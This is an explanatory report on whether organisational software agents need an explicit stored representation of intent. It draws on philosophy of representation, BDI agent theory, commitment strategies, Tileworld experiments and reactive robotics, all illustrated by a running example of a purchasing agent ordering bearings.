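# Whether autonomous agents in organisations need an explicit representation of intent

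## What it means for an agent to represent intent explicitly

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective. Companies and public bodies now run software agents that buy supplies, schedule work, write code and answer customers. Many of these are language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions and calls other software to carry them out. Such an agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person, an organisation or another agent. The principal's intent is the result it wants, the purpose behind that result and the limits on how the agent may pursue it. The agent's designer can store that intent in a separate component that the rest of the system consults, write it as a line in the agent's instructions, or state it nowhere and rely on the agent to behave as if it had the right goal.

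### An order for bearings

Suppose a production planner at a factory tells a purchasing agent to buy 500 bearings by Friday, for at most 12,000 euros, so that production line 3 does not stop. That request combines a task, a deadline, a spending limit and a purpose, which are worth distinguishing.

A goal is a state of affairs to bring about or maintain, here 500 bearings in the warehouse by Friday. A plan is a set of steps towards it, here asking some suppliers for quotes, picking one, placing the order and chasing the delivery. The 12,000 euros are a limit, which rules out some ways of reaching the goal. The purpose, and the only reason for ordering the bearings, is to keep line 3 running. Achieving the goal usually achieves the purpose, but either can be achieved without the other. If the best supplier can deliver only 450 bearings by Friday, the agent misses the goal, although line 3 may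 keep running until the other 50 arrive. If 500 bearings of the wrong diameter arrive on Thursday, the agent has met the goal as worded, but the line stops.

An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed itself to. Suppose an agent is choosing between a cheap supplier that delivers on Friday and a more expensive one that delivers on Wednesday. While comparing them, it may favour the cheap one without yet intending to buy from it. It has an intention once it settles on a supplier and stops treating the choice as open. Many philosophers think this settledness separates intending something from merely wanting it.

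Intent also has owners, and the bearing order has three. The company wants to keep its lines running, hold down stock and buy only from suppliers it has vetted. The planner wants line 3 to run, and may have asked for 500 bearings when 350 would do because she likes to have spares. The agent intends to buy from the Wednesday supplier. The company can reasonably count as an owner, since *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency* (Barnard and Simon, 2003) notes that people speak of organisations both as made up of agents and as agents themselves. Ownership matters mostly because it determines who may change what. The planner can cut the quantity to 350 and the agent can switch suppliers, but neither can waive the company's vetting rule.

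### Explicit, implicit and tacit

People readily credit a machine with a goal that it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reports a programmer's complaint about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark predicted the program's play quite well, yet nothing in the program had that content. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) explains how this could happen. Imagine a program that considers its low-ranking pieces first, moves a stronger piece only if it finds no good move among them, and favours aggressive moves in its scoring. Low-ranking pieces have few aggressive moves in the opening, so the program brings out its queen much too soon. Similarly, someone who watches a purchasing agent spend 11,000 euros on bearings every month cannot tell whether it is following a limit of 12,000 or whether bearings have simply been cheap.

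Dennett's definition of explicit representation is stricter than everyday usage. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes it from Dennett's 1982 paper *Styles of Mental Representation*. A system represents something explicitly only if a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string, exists in the functionally relevant place in the system. The object must belong to a system of elements that have an interpretation, and there must be a mechanism for reading it. A database field that holds the number 12,000 meets the last condition if the purchasing software reads that field as a price ceiling. A sticky note on the planner's monitor with the same number fails it, because nothing in the agent can read the note.

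Dennett counts information as implicitly represented if it follows logically from what is represented explicitly. For example, a record with a quantity of 500 and a maximum price of 24 euros each implies a total of at most 12,000 euros, even though it doesn't contain that figure. Chandler doubts that implied information explains any behaviour unless the system can derive it. This seems right for software, since some program has to calculate the 12,000 euro limit before an order can be blocked for exceeding it.

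The remaining kind is tacit representation, which Dennett explains mostly through examples. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the best known, the pocket calculator. Its circuits add correctly without looking up any rule of arithmetic. A calculator that worked from a stored table of sums would hold those sums explicitly. Chandler fairly complains that Dennett never properly defined "tacit". Spitzer proposes that a tacit representation is the structure that gives a system some disposition, although the system never consults it. By that definition, a language model's learned preference for cheap suppliers would be tacit. It would lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where no single entry means "cheap".

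Under Dennett's definition, information is either explicit or not. In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh instead treats explicitness as a matter of degree. The more work a system must do to extract a piece of information, the less explicitly it has that information. For example, the numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but a reader has to calculate to get the number from the phrase.

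Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lays out how the argument runs. Kirsh starts from printed words, which seem the clearest case of explicitness. A word has a definite location, keeps its meaning when somebody moves it, has a definite meaning in the first place, and gives up that meaning directly to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh thinks it a mistake to carry these properties straight over to representations in general, and he replaces them with conditions on use:

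- The system can easily separate one symbol from another.
- It can trivially tell which symbol it has and what the symbol means.
- It can read the symbol in constant time, that is, within a fixed bound, and the symbol fits within its span of attention.
- What the symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes that it sets off in constant time.

Explicitness depends on the reader as well as the thing being read. A purchase order scanned as an image is explicit to a human planner, but much less explicit to a program that reads numbers from a field.

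Steiner objects that definitions based on ease of access confuse the stored item with the abilities of whoever uses it. A representation that only one module can reach still exists and still affects what that module does. Such definitions also blur the difference between information a system could access and information it is using now. Steiner's alternative requires only a distinct structure whose function is to carry the content in that system at that time. Martínez and Ezquerro (1998) had already looked for a middle ground in *Explicitness with psychological ground*, combining a structural requirement with a sliding scale.

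An engineer can draw on both Steiner and Kirsh because they answer different questions. Steiner asks whether the item is there at all. In software, an explicit representation of intent is a stored item that a person or program can read, compare and change without having to infer it from behaviour. Kirsh asks what can access the item and how easily, which depends on the rest of the system. An intent component and an add-on are both explicit, but they differ in how they connect to that system. An intent component is a distinct part that stores goals or intentions and that other parts consult and update. An add-on is a statement of the goal that no other part is built to consult.

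### Four places to keep the order

An agent can buy the bearings by following a plain reorder rule: when stock falls below 200, order 500 from the cheapest approved supplier. The rule doesn't mention line 3. Cummins gives a similar example of directions to his house that consist only of turns and landmarks. Together with the actual streets, the directions determine where he lives, but nobody could work out the address from the directions alone. The reorder rule depends on the factory in the same way, because it keeps line 3 running only as long as line 3 uses those bearings at roughly the usual rate.

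Other information is implicit in the order of the steps. If a purchasing script can reach its payment step only after the price passes a check, reaching that step implies that the price was acceptable, even though no record contains this information.

The rule is explicitly stored in a file, but Cummins argues that the file is data for the interpreter, the separate program that runs the rule. The purchasing program only executes the rule and cannot use it as a premise or assess whether it is still a good one. Even if the program could read the rule, the rule would not include what the bearings are for. A goal that is implicit in fixed rules is therefore neither an intent component nor an add-on, because it is not stated anywhere.

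Barnard and Simon would go further and deny that such a system pursues a goal at all, because it lacks the capacity to represent one. In their view, it acts for the sake of its goal only in the way a river flows for the sake of reaching the sea. Dennett, by contrast, attributes goals wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, an approach he calls the "intentional stance". Barnard and Simon concede that successful actions look the same from outside whether or not the system represents a goal. Their argument is about what should count as goal-directed, and it leaves open whether lacking a represented goal makes the reorder rule any worse at keeping line 3 supplied.

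The obvious way to give a language-model agent an explicit representation of intent is to put the planner's sentence in the prompt, the text the model receives before it acts. The sentence easily passes Dennett's test because it is a structured string, in a language, in a place where the model reads it. But it is still an add-on. The model reads it along with everything else in its context window, the limited text it can take into account at one time. No part of the system has the task of finding that sentence, comparing a purchase with it or rewriting it when the planner changes her mind, and the payment software never receives it.

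The label "add-on" means only that no other part of the system can count on the line having been read or followed. The model does read the line and may well act on it, which may be enough for some jobs.

When the store is inside the agent, it is a record that other parts of the agent read and update. It has fields for the quantity, the deadline, the ceiling, the purpose, the chosen supplier and the state of the order. The planning part reads the record before it proposes a step. A controller then compares each proposed purchase with the ceiling. The controller is ordinary software around the language model that tracks state and decides which proposed actions go ahead. When the agent settles on the Wednesday supplier, it writes that choice into the record, and later steps start from there. Such a record is an intent component. The classical example is the belief-desire-intention agent, which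 keeps separate stores for what it believes, wants and has committed to.

Whether a record counts as an intent component depends much more on how the agent uses it than on its format. A well-structured goals file that the agent writes but nothing reads is an add-on. The prompt line becomes a crude intent component if the controller takes the figure of 12,000 from it, checks every order against that figure and updates the line on the planner's instructions.

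The record can also be stored outside the agent, for example in the company's order system, where the planner, the purchasing agent, the accounts software and a scheduling agent can all read it and some can change it. A shared store is also an intent component, provided the agent and the others consult it as they work. A log entry that no part of the system reads is still an add-on, wherever it is stored.

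Sharing the record does create extra work for each reader. Kirsh (2009) observes in *Interaction, External Representations and Sense Making* that people typically orient a map to their surroundings before they find their way with it. Similarly, an agent that opens the shared record must match "line 3" to the scheduling system's code for that line and find out how many of the 500 bearings have already arrived.

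### The test of need

An organisation needs an intent component for a given job if every available alternative either fails or does the job worse overall, counting money, delay, computing, staff time and mistakes. Usefulness alone is too weak a test, because almost any record of a goal will help somebody at some point. The comparison must also count the work of building the component and keeping its entries current, and the harm an out-of-date entry can do. For the 12,000-euro ceiling, the alternatives include a payment card with a spending limit and a clerk who approves each order. A case for the component would have to show that each of them fails or does worse overall.

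The alternatives have to be ones the agent can actually use. Kirsh holds that knowledge implicit in a system need not count as represented if it is prohibitively difficult to recover. By the same reasoning, reconstructing the purpose of the order from emails, production schedules and past purchases is an available alternative only if the agent can do it with reasonable effort before Friday.

The test applies to one job at a time, and an organisation could need the component for one and do without it for the next. The candidates are these:

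- Holding the agent to a plan means that, having chosen the Wednesday supplier, it does not reopen the choice every time a new quote arrives.
- Preserving the goal over long work means that after several days of messages and quotes the agent is still trying to get 500 bearings for line 3.
- Passing intent on in delegation means that a second agent, asked to collect the quotes, receives enough of the purpose and limits to act sensibly.
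- Exposing conflicts means that a person or program notices when the order clashes with another aim of the company, such as a freeze on spending.
- Supporting teamwork means that a scheduling agent which has planned Saturday's shift around the delivery hears about it if the delivery falls through.
- Checking actions means comparing a proposed purchase with what the agent was supposed to be buying, and why, before any money leaves the account.
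- Allowing revision means that when the planner cancels the run on line 3, the agent stops pursuing the bearings and deals with any order it has already placed.

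## How a stored intention keeps an agent to its plan

An agent that reopened its choice of supplier with every new quote might spend the week comparing quotes and never place the order. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this sort of problem, and in the late 1980s computer scientists began designing software agents based on it. These agents store their current intentions and use them to limit what they consider next.

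### Why an intention is more than a strong desire

Most earlier philosophical theories explained intentions in terms of beliefs and desires. On such an account, a planner who intends to visit a supplier on Monday wants to go more than she wants to do anything else that day, and believes she will go. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, argues that intentions have roles that beliefs and desires do not fill. He treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people organise their activities over time.

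The planner can rationally want both to visit the supplier on Monday and to spend Monday at the factory, but she cannot rationally intend both if she knows that the trip takes all day. Intending the trip, unlike merely wanting it, also gives her details to work out, such as which train to catch. If a colleague then proposes a Monday meeting, she would treat a mere desire to travel as one more thing to weigh, but if she intends to travel, she has already settled the matter unless something important has changed.

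The difference is easiest to see when two options are equally good. If two suppliers offer the same bearings at the same price on the same day, the agent's beliefs and desires favour neither. Once the agent settles on one, it has new tasks, such as filling in that supplier's order form, and the other supplier's identical offer gives it no reason to start again. A defender of the older view could reply that choosing creates a new desire to stick with the choice. But that desire would have to persist when rival offers appear, and it would then have the role that Bratman gives to intention.

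### Plans that limit further thinking

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies the theory to agents with limited computing time. In decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent with unlimited computing power could redo that calculation at every instant. A real agent needs time to do it, and the longer it takes, the more likely it is that the facts it started from have changed. AI planning programs of the time typically had a similar weakness, because they worked out a plan in advance and assumed that nothing would change before they carried it out.

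Bratman and colleagues' solution is to have the agent's existing plans narrow what it has to reason about. These plans are usually partial. For example, the purchasing agent may intend to have 500 bearings by Friday without having decided which supplier to use. The agent can then concentrate on filling that gap through means-end reasoning, the search for ways to achieve an end it already has, instead of asking from scratch what to do today. It may put off choosing a supplier, but it has to choose one in time to get the bearings by Friday.

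Adopted plans also screen out options, because a compatibility filter checks each new option against them. If the agent has committed most of this week's budget to bearings, the filter rejects an offer of discounted lubricant that would use the same money. The agent then deliberates over the remaining options, weighing them against each other and forming new intentions.

The filter is useful only if it runs much faster than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only for conflicts that are easy to detect, such as two actions that overlap in time. It could also be allowed some mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't.

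Agents make plans without knowing everything that will happen, so the design also includes a filter override. This is a set of conditions under which the agent should reconsider its plan in light of a conflicting option that the filter would otherwise reject. For the bearing order, one such condition might be a quote at least 20% below the price already agreed. An agent is cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it does not. Either behaviour can turn out badly, as Bratman and colleagues illustrate with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment and sets off to replace the picture tube in a faulty display.

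| What the robot finds | What it does | Whether that paid off |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, because the plan stays the same |
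| A spare tube of another type, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube of another type, slightly better and easy to assess | Carries on | No, because a quick comparison was worth making |
| A spare tube of another type, slightly better, but assessing it would displace important work | Carries on | Yes, even though it fits the inferior tube |

No override can avoid all the bad outcomes, because a more sensitive one makes the agent waste more thought and a less sensitive one makes it miss more opportunities. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent with an ideal override would deliberate only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, so it might as well skip the deliberation and make the change straight away.

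The designer can therefore only aim for good results on average. This means judging an agent's habits of reconsideration by their consequences, and its individual decisions by whether they follow from good habits. Bratman later conjectured that this standard suits software planners better than people. For reflective human planners, he prefers a more restricted approach.

### A goal that persists

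The 1988 design does not specify exactly when an agent may give up an intention. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, try to make those conditions explicit in a formal logic. They define intention in terms of beliefs, goals and time. Their main building block is the persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out as follows for an agent x and a condition p:

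$$
\begin{aligned}
(\text{P-GOAL}\ x\ p) \equiv\ & (\text{GOAL}\ x\ (\text{LATER}\ p)) \\
& \wedge\ (\text{BEL}\ x\ \neg p) \\
& \wedge\ [\text{BEFORE}\ ((\text{BEL}\ x\ p) \vee (\text{BEL}\ x\ \Box \neg p))\ \ \neg(\text{GOAL}\ x\ (\text{LATER}\ p))]
\end{aligned}
$$

GOAL and BEL stand for the agent's goals and beliefs. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and the box means "always". In words, x has the goal that p will become true and believes that p is false now. Before x gives up the goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. If p is "500 bearings are in the warehouse", the agent keeps trying until it believes that they have arrived or that they never will.

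An intention to do something is then a special kind of persistent goal. The agent is committed to doing the action just after believing that it is about to do it, which rules out accidents. If a software fault sends an order that the agent was still drafting, the agent has not carried out its intention, even though the bearings arrive. Cohen and Levesque also describe a weaker commitment, which the agent can drop when its reason for it no longer holds.

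The definition distinguishes what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Suppose the purchasing agent has a persistent goal to get 500 bearings and believes that getting them will always fill the last free shelf in the warehouse. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, it does not follow that the agent has a persistent goal to fill the shelf. So if the bearings end up on a different shelf, the agent doesn't look for something else to put on the first one. Creel notes that this treatment works in many cases but, as Cohen and Levesque admit, not perfectly.

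Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that an agent in the same system has to adopt as ordinary goals some facts that it merely believes to be inevitable. They treat intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goals, and they loosen the links between the three. In their system, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that pain is inevitable, without having pain as a goal.

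Munindar Singh thought Cohen and Levesque had misunderstood commitment. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh (1991) describes Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe would be sensible to give up, even though he has not reached Mars and still believes he could. The weaker commitment would not let him give up if his reason for going was to get into the history books and he still wants that.

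Singh argues that the obvious repair, letting agents drop intentions that have become too demanding, would reduce the rule to "intend something as long as it is useful to do so", which he regards as a tautology. The repair would also defeat the purpose of having intentions, because an agent that checks at every moment whether its intention is still useful saves no deliberation.

In Singh's alternative, commitment measures how much effort or risk the agent will put into an intention. The agent sets that level when it adopts the intention, based on how much it expects to gain. It reconsiders only when it has gone well over that level or has no easy and safe options left to try. A purchasing agent might allow itself 30 messages to get the bearings from the Wednesday supplier, and review that choice if the bearings still have not arrived. A rational agent should therefore not be more committed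 to its means than to its ends. In this example, it shouldn't put more effort into rescuing the Wednesday order than it would put into getting the bearings at all.

Singh made further objections in a 1992 paper that Creel discusses. A persistent goal must concern something the agent believes is not yet true, so an agent that has just done something cannot intend to do it again. For example, a purchasing agent that has just sent the supplier a reminder could not intend to send another. An agent also cannot hold several intentions at once if it isn't sure which it will finish first.

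Singh also objects to a theorem under which persistent goals eventually come true, even if nobody tries to achieve them. In his example, Singh has a persistent goal that the German politician Helmut Kohl will stand on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never concludes that this will not happen, and is never wrong when he believes that it has happened, the theorem implies that Kohl will get there.

Creel fixes the problem with repeated actions by having agents intend an action for the sake of a particular outcome. The agent would then send the second reminder to get the reply that the first one failed to get. Most of these faults lie in Cohen and Levesque's definitions and don't undermine the general idea that an agent should keep an intention until some stated condition ends it. Joe's case shows, though, that the choice of condition matters.

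### The bearing order, cycle by cycle

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the program loop of a belief-desire-intention agent. Besides its three stores, the agent has a queue of events. In each cycle it goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the event queue and lists its options.
2. It deliberates and selects some of them.
3. It adds these to its intentions.
4. It carries out an action, if one of its intentions calls for one now.
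5. It collects new events from outside.
6. It drops the desires and intentions that it has achieved, and then those that have become impossible.

In the first cycle, the planner's request is in the queue. The agent accepts it and stores the intention to have 500 bearings by Friday, without specifying a supplier. It then asks two approved suppliers for quotes. It has nothing to drop yet.

When the second cycle begins, both quotes have arrived. One supplier asks 10,800 euros for delivery on Friday, and the other asks 11,700 euros for delivery on Wednesday. The agent picks Wednesday delivery because that leaves two days to spare. It stores this choice as the means of fulfilling the intention it already has, places the order, and drops the intention to get quotes.

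A third approved supplier then offers Thursday delivery for 11,500 euros. Rao and Georgeff leave it to the designer to decide how the agent generates options, so the loop alone doesn't determine whether the agent considers this offer. If every quote became an option, the agent would keep stopping to compare suppliers. Here, the designer has told it to ignore quotes for goods already on order unless they save at least 1,000 euros. This one doesn't, so the agent spends the third cycle booking a slot to unload the delivery.

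On Tuesday the Wednesday supplier has a fire and cannot deliver until the following week. The agent updates its beliefs, and at the end of the fourth cycle it drops the intention to buy from that supplier. It still intends to have 500 bearings by Friday, but it has no means of getting them. In the fifth cycle it orders from the Friday supplier instead. When the bearings arrive, it drops the original intention because it has achieved it.

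This agent gave up on the Wednesday supplier because it has what Rao and Georgeff call single-minded commitment. They compare three commitment strategies:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it. It would have gone on waiting for the supplier that had the fire.
- A single-minded agent also drops an intention once it no longer believes that it can achieve it.
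- An open-minded agent keeps an unachieved intention only as long as it is still one of its goals.

In their 1991 notation, the rule for single-minded commitment is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi) \supset \\
&\quad \text{inevitable}\big(\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\ \,\text{U}\ \,(\text{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big)
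\end{aligned}
$$

Here φ is the intended condition, the diamond means "eventually" and U means "until". "Inevitable" means true on every path the future could take, and "optional" means true on at least one. The agent therefore keeps its intention until it believes φ is true, or until it no longer believes that any path leads to φ. The rule for blind commitment omits the second condition. The rule for open-minded commitment replaces the last BEL with GOAL. Since Rao and Georgeff's agents can only have goals that they believe to be possible, open-minded agents also drop an intention once they no longer believe they can achieve it.

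If the planner cancels the run on line 3, a single-minded agent carries on buying the bearings because they are still obtainable. An open-minded agent stops if the cancellation has removed the goal from its store. Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. That would suit the bearing order fairly well. The planner could change her mind at any time, but the agent would not look for other suppliers while the chosen one could still deliver.

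Rao and Georgeff used single-minded commitment in OASIS, an air traffic management system that was undergoing trials at Sydney airport in 1995. One of its agents calculated the best landing sequence for arriving aircraft and kept to it until all of them had landed, or until the agent no longer believed that the next one could arrive at its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, the agent would have recalculated after any change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still land on schedule. The system ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once on live radar data, so the approach was workable at that scale. But Rao and Georgeff do not compare it with a system that recalculated every time, so the trial is not evidence that commitment led to better landings.

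### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Tileworld made such comparisons possible. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated grid on which a robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes. The holes appear and disappear unpredictably, at a rate the experimenter controls. The robot follows the 1988 design, so the experimenter can also adjust how readily it reconsiders its plans. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best setting to depend on the environment, but their experiments were only a first step towards testing this.

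Kinny and Georgeff (1991) ran a fuller test in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They simplified the game by removing the tiles, so that the robot scored by reaching a hole before it disappeared. The world kept changing while the robot planned. A bold robot finished its current plan before making a new one, while a cautious robot planned again after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and measured each robot's score as a share of the points available.

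All the robots did worse as the world changed faster. The bold robot did better in slowly changing worlds, where the cautious one wasted time making new plans when nothing had happened. In rapidly changing worlds the cautious robot could do better, because the bold one kept heading for holes that had disappeared and missed new ones nearby. The cautious robot also did better when planning took less time.

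Kinny and Georgeff also tested robots that replanned only when particular events occurred. A robot that replanned when its target hole disappeared outperformed one that carried on to the empty square. Rao and Georgeff call the first strategy single-minded commitment and the second blind commitment. The comparison relied on the robot detecting the hole's disappearance immediately, much as an agent would need to receive the supplier's message about the fire promptly.

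About a decade later, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge extended these experiments to worlds where the robot could see only part of the grid and its actions did not always work. Again, no single policy was best in every world. They then built an agent that chose its own policy as it ran, by estimating whether more thinking would be worth the time it took. This agent outperformed agents with fixed policies.

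If a world is small enough, an agent may not need commitment. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and values of the results. Solving it gives the best action for every state, so an agent can look up what to do at each step without storing an intention. In comparisons on simplified versions of Tileworld, agents that used full solutions beat belief-desire-intention agents whenever solving the model in full was feasible. Where it wasn't, belief-desire-intention agents sometimes beat agents that used approximate solutions.

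Some researchers have combined the two approaches. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024) builds on a logic that uses Markov decision processes to represent uncertain beliefs and intentions over time. It also notes that researchers have studied intention revision much less than belief revision.

Tileworld leaves out some good reasons for commitment. The robot can abandon a hole without incurring a penalty or disrupting another agent's plans. A purchasing agent that cancels an order may owe a fee, and the scheduling agent may have arranged Saturday's shift around the bearings. Results from Tileworld may therefore understate the value of commitment in a factory.

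### How often to check

A simple calculation, made for this report and not part of these experiments, helps explain the pattern. Suppose an agent checks every k steps whether its plan is still good, and each check uses c units of resources. At each step, some change spoils the plan with probability p. Every step the agent takes between that change and its next check wastes w units.

The checks cost c/k per step. The probability of a spoiled plan between two checks is about pk, and on average the change comes halfway through, which wastes about k/2 steps. The expected waste between two checks is therefore about pk × wk/2, or pwk/2 per step. Adding the two costs gives:

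$$
\text{cost per step} \approx \frac{c}{k} + \frac{pwk}{2}, \qquad \text{lowest at } k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{pw}}
$$

With c = 2, w = 1 and p = 0.01, the agent should check every 20 steps, for a total loss of about 0.2 per step. Checking at every step would raise the loss to about 2, ten times as much. If the world changes four times as fast (p = 0.04), the best interval falls to 10 steps. Bold agents therefore do well when the world changes slowly and worse when it changes quickly, as Kinny and Georgeff found.

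The interval does not have to be exact. With p = 0.01, checking every 10 steps or every 40 costs about 0.25 per step, only a quarter more than the minimum. The approximation becomes inaccurate when the interval is so long that the plan will probably be spoiled before the next check.

The burden of a check matters as much as the rate of change. If that burden were only 0.02, the agent should look again every 2 steps. Making checks easier therefore weakens the case for commitment as a way to save thought, but not the case based on cancellation fees or other people's plans.

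### The loop in language-model agents

In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) maps the belief-desire-intention loop onto agents built around generative models. Beliefs become the agent's memory and its record of the world's state. Desires become its goals, together with constraints such as budgets and safety limits. Intentions become active plans and queued calls to other software.

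The language model can draft a plan, but the software around it determines whether the agent adopts it. An adoption filter might check that the plan is feasible or require a person's approval. The agent then works through the plan in validated steps, while a monitor checks for new evidence or conditions that no longer hold. A reconsideration policy sets how often the agent should replan and what should trigger it.

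For the bearing order, the language model could propose the Wednesday supplier, and the controller could adopt that proposal if the price is below 12,000 euros. The controller would then keep the order in place when the Thursday quote arrives, and ask the model for a new plan after the fire. Keeping to the plan would not depend on the language model rejecting every new quote. The design makes sense, but Nowaczyk supports it with general principles and a worked example about diagnosing faults in vehicles. The chapter does not test whether a language model with the plan in its prompt would stick to it less well than one with a controller.

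The Tileworld experiments are evidence for commitment, which an agent can have without a separate store of intentions. Any agent that doesn't replan at every step must carry its plan forward, and Rao and Georgeff argue that the chosen course of action therefore has to be part of the system's state. But they say it does not need an identifiable data structure. In their simplified version of the Procedural Reasoning System, each intention is implicit in a stack of related plans, much as an ordinary program keeps a record of the routines it is in the middle of running. A bold Tileworld robot could get by with a list of moves and a marker for the next one, without recording which hole the moves are for.

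An agent needs more information to commit more selectively. To stop when its target disappears, the robot has to keep track of which hole it was heading for. To rule out a conflicting purchase, the agent needs a record of its existing orders in a form it can compare with the new one. A designer could sometimes write a specific rule instead, such as one that consults the planner whenever a supplier cancels, but that only covers events the designer thought of.

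Rao and Georgeff give mainly practical reasons for having separate stores. They find the stores useful when an agent has to communicate with people or other software, and expect them to make systems easier to build, maintain and verify. They report that changing the tactics in an air-combat simulation took two months when the pilots' reasoning was written as rules in Fortran, and less than a day after they replaced those rules with plans. However, much of that improvement could have come from writing the reasoning in a more readable language.

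## How agents pursue goals without storing them

While Bratman and colleagues were designing agents around stored plans, other researchers were building robots and programs that pursued goals without storing either plans or the goals themselves. Most of the case against an intent component rests on these systems. Language models now add to it, because their goals are hard to locate even for someone who can inspect every number in the network.

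### Robots that act in layers

In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) recalls that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into three parts. A sensing system turned sensor data into a model of the world, a planning system used the model to work out what to do, and an execution system carried out the plan.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected this design in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He built robots from layers that each connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from bumping into things. A second layer made it wander by picking a new random heading every few seconds. A third looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the wandering. The lowest layer kept running, so the robot would still dodge anyone who stepped in front of it. The third layer held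 a direction to steer in, but nothing in the robot recorded that it was exploring, or why. Brooks argued that such a robot's purpose is implicit in its layers, and that only an observer attributes a central representation to it.

Herbert, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back once the hand had closed. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert carried it off just as it would a can it had found on its own, because no part of the robot kept track of whether it had been reaching for one.

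Brooks's main argument was that a robot does less work by looking at the world again than by keeping a stored model up to date. Similarly, a purchasing agent can check the order system instead of remembering what it has ordered. This only works for information the agent can look up. If the planner mentions a spending limit in a meeting and nobody writes it down, the agent has no way to find it.

### A video game played without plans

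*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo. It controls a penguin that kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. The part of Pengi that makes decisions consists entirely of combinational logic (circuits whose output depends only on their current input), so it can't carry a plan from one moment to the next.

Suppose no ice cube is in line with the bee, but the penguin could line one up by kicking it against another cube. A planning program would list four steps: walk to the cube, kick it, walk round it, and kick it at the bee. It would then have to keep checking that the bee hadn't moved. Pengi may well make the same four moves, but it makes the last kick because it detects a cube in line with a bee, while the planning program makes it because it has reached step four. Pengi stores no plan, so it has none to repair if the bee moves.

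Agre and Chapman report that Pengi plays "a pretty decent game", although it does silly things in situations they hadn't wired it for. Pengi represents some things in terms of its aims, such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which refers to different bees at different times. Vera and Simon later argued that systems like these are thoroughly symbolic, contrary to what their designers thought. Even if they are right, a label for the bee Pengi is chasing doesn't state that killing bees is the aim, and no other part of the program could use the label to change that aim.

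Agre and Chapman accept that many activities need plans, and suggest that Pengi might have to refer to one if the game got harder. But they object to treating a plan as a program that a simple mechanism executes step by step. They prefer to treat it as communication, which a competent agent interprets along with everything else it can see.

They illustrate this with directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The directions were to go left out of the door, down to the end of the street, straight over Essex Street, left up the hill and first right. The directions left out both a detour round a fence and a car park that might look like a turning, and Essex Street had no sign at that corner. Using these directions, three people who didn't know the area all found the station.

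This view supports the simplest design for a language-model agent, which is to put the planner's sentence in the prompt. A capable model can work out the rest from the quotes and the stock records, and a detailed record of steps might only hinder it. This assumes that the agent keeps using the sentence, which is less certain over a long task, where goal drift can occur.

### Compiling the bearing order

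Agre and Chapman designed Pengi's network by imagining common situations in the game. Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein found a way to automate much of this work. The designer writes down goals, and a compiler translates them into a circuit that contains none. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) explains that mainstream AI systems stored beliefs and goals as symbols and repeatedly deduced from them what to do, which often took too long for a machine that had to react quickly. In *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, Kaelbling later included factory controllers and software meeting schedulers, as well as robots, among the agents the method could describe.

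The language for stating the goals is Gapps, which Kaelbling (1988) introduced in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*. It has three basic kinds of goal: "do" means taking an action now, "ach" means making a condition true as soon as possible, and "maint" means keeping a condition true. The designer also writes reduction rules, each of which replaces a goal with something more specific. In slightly simplified notation, three rules are enough for the bearing order:

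```
(defgoalr (ach stocked)
  (if in-stock
      (do purchasing wait)
      (if order-open (ach received) (ach ordered))))

(defgoalr (ach received)
  (if at-dock
      (do purchasing book-in)
      (do purchasing wait)))

(defgoalr (ach ordered)
  (if good-quote
      (do purchasing accept-quote)
      (if quotes-pending
          (do purchasing wait)
          (do purchasing request-quotes))))
```

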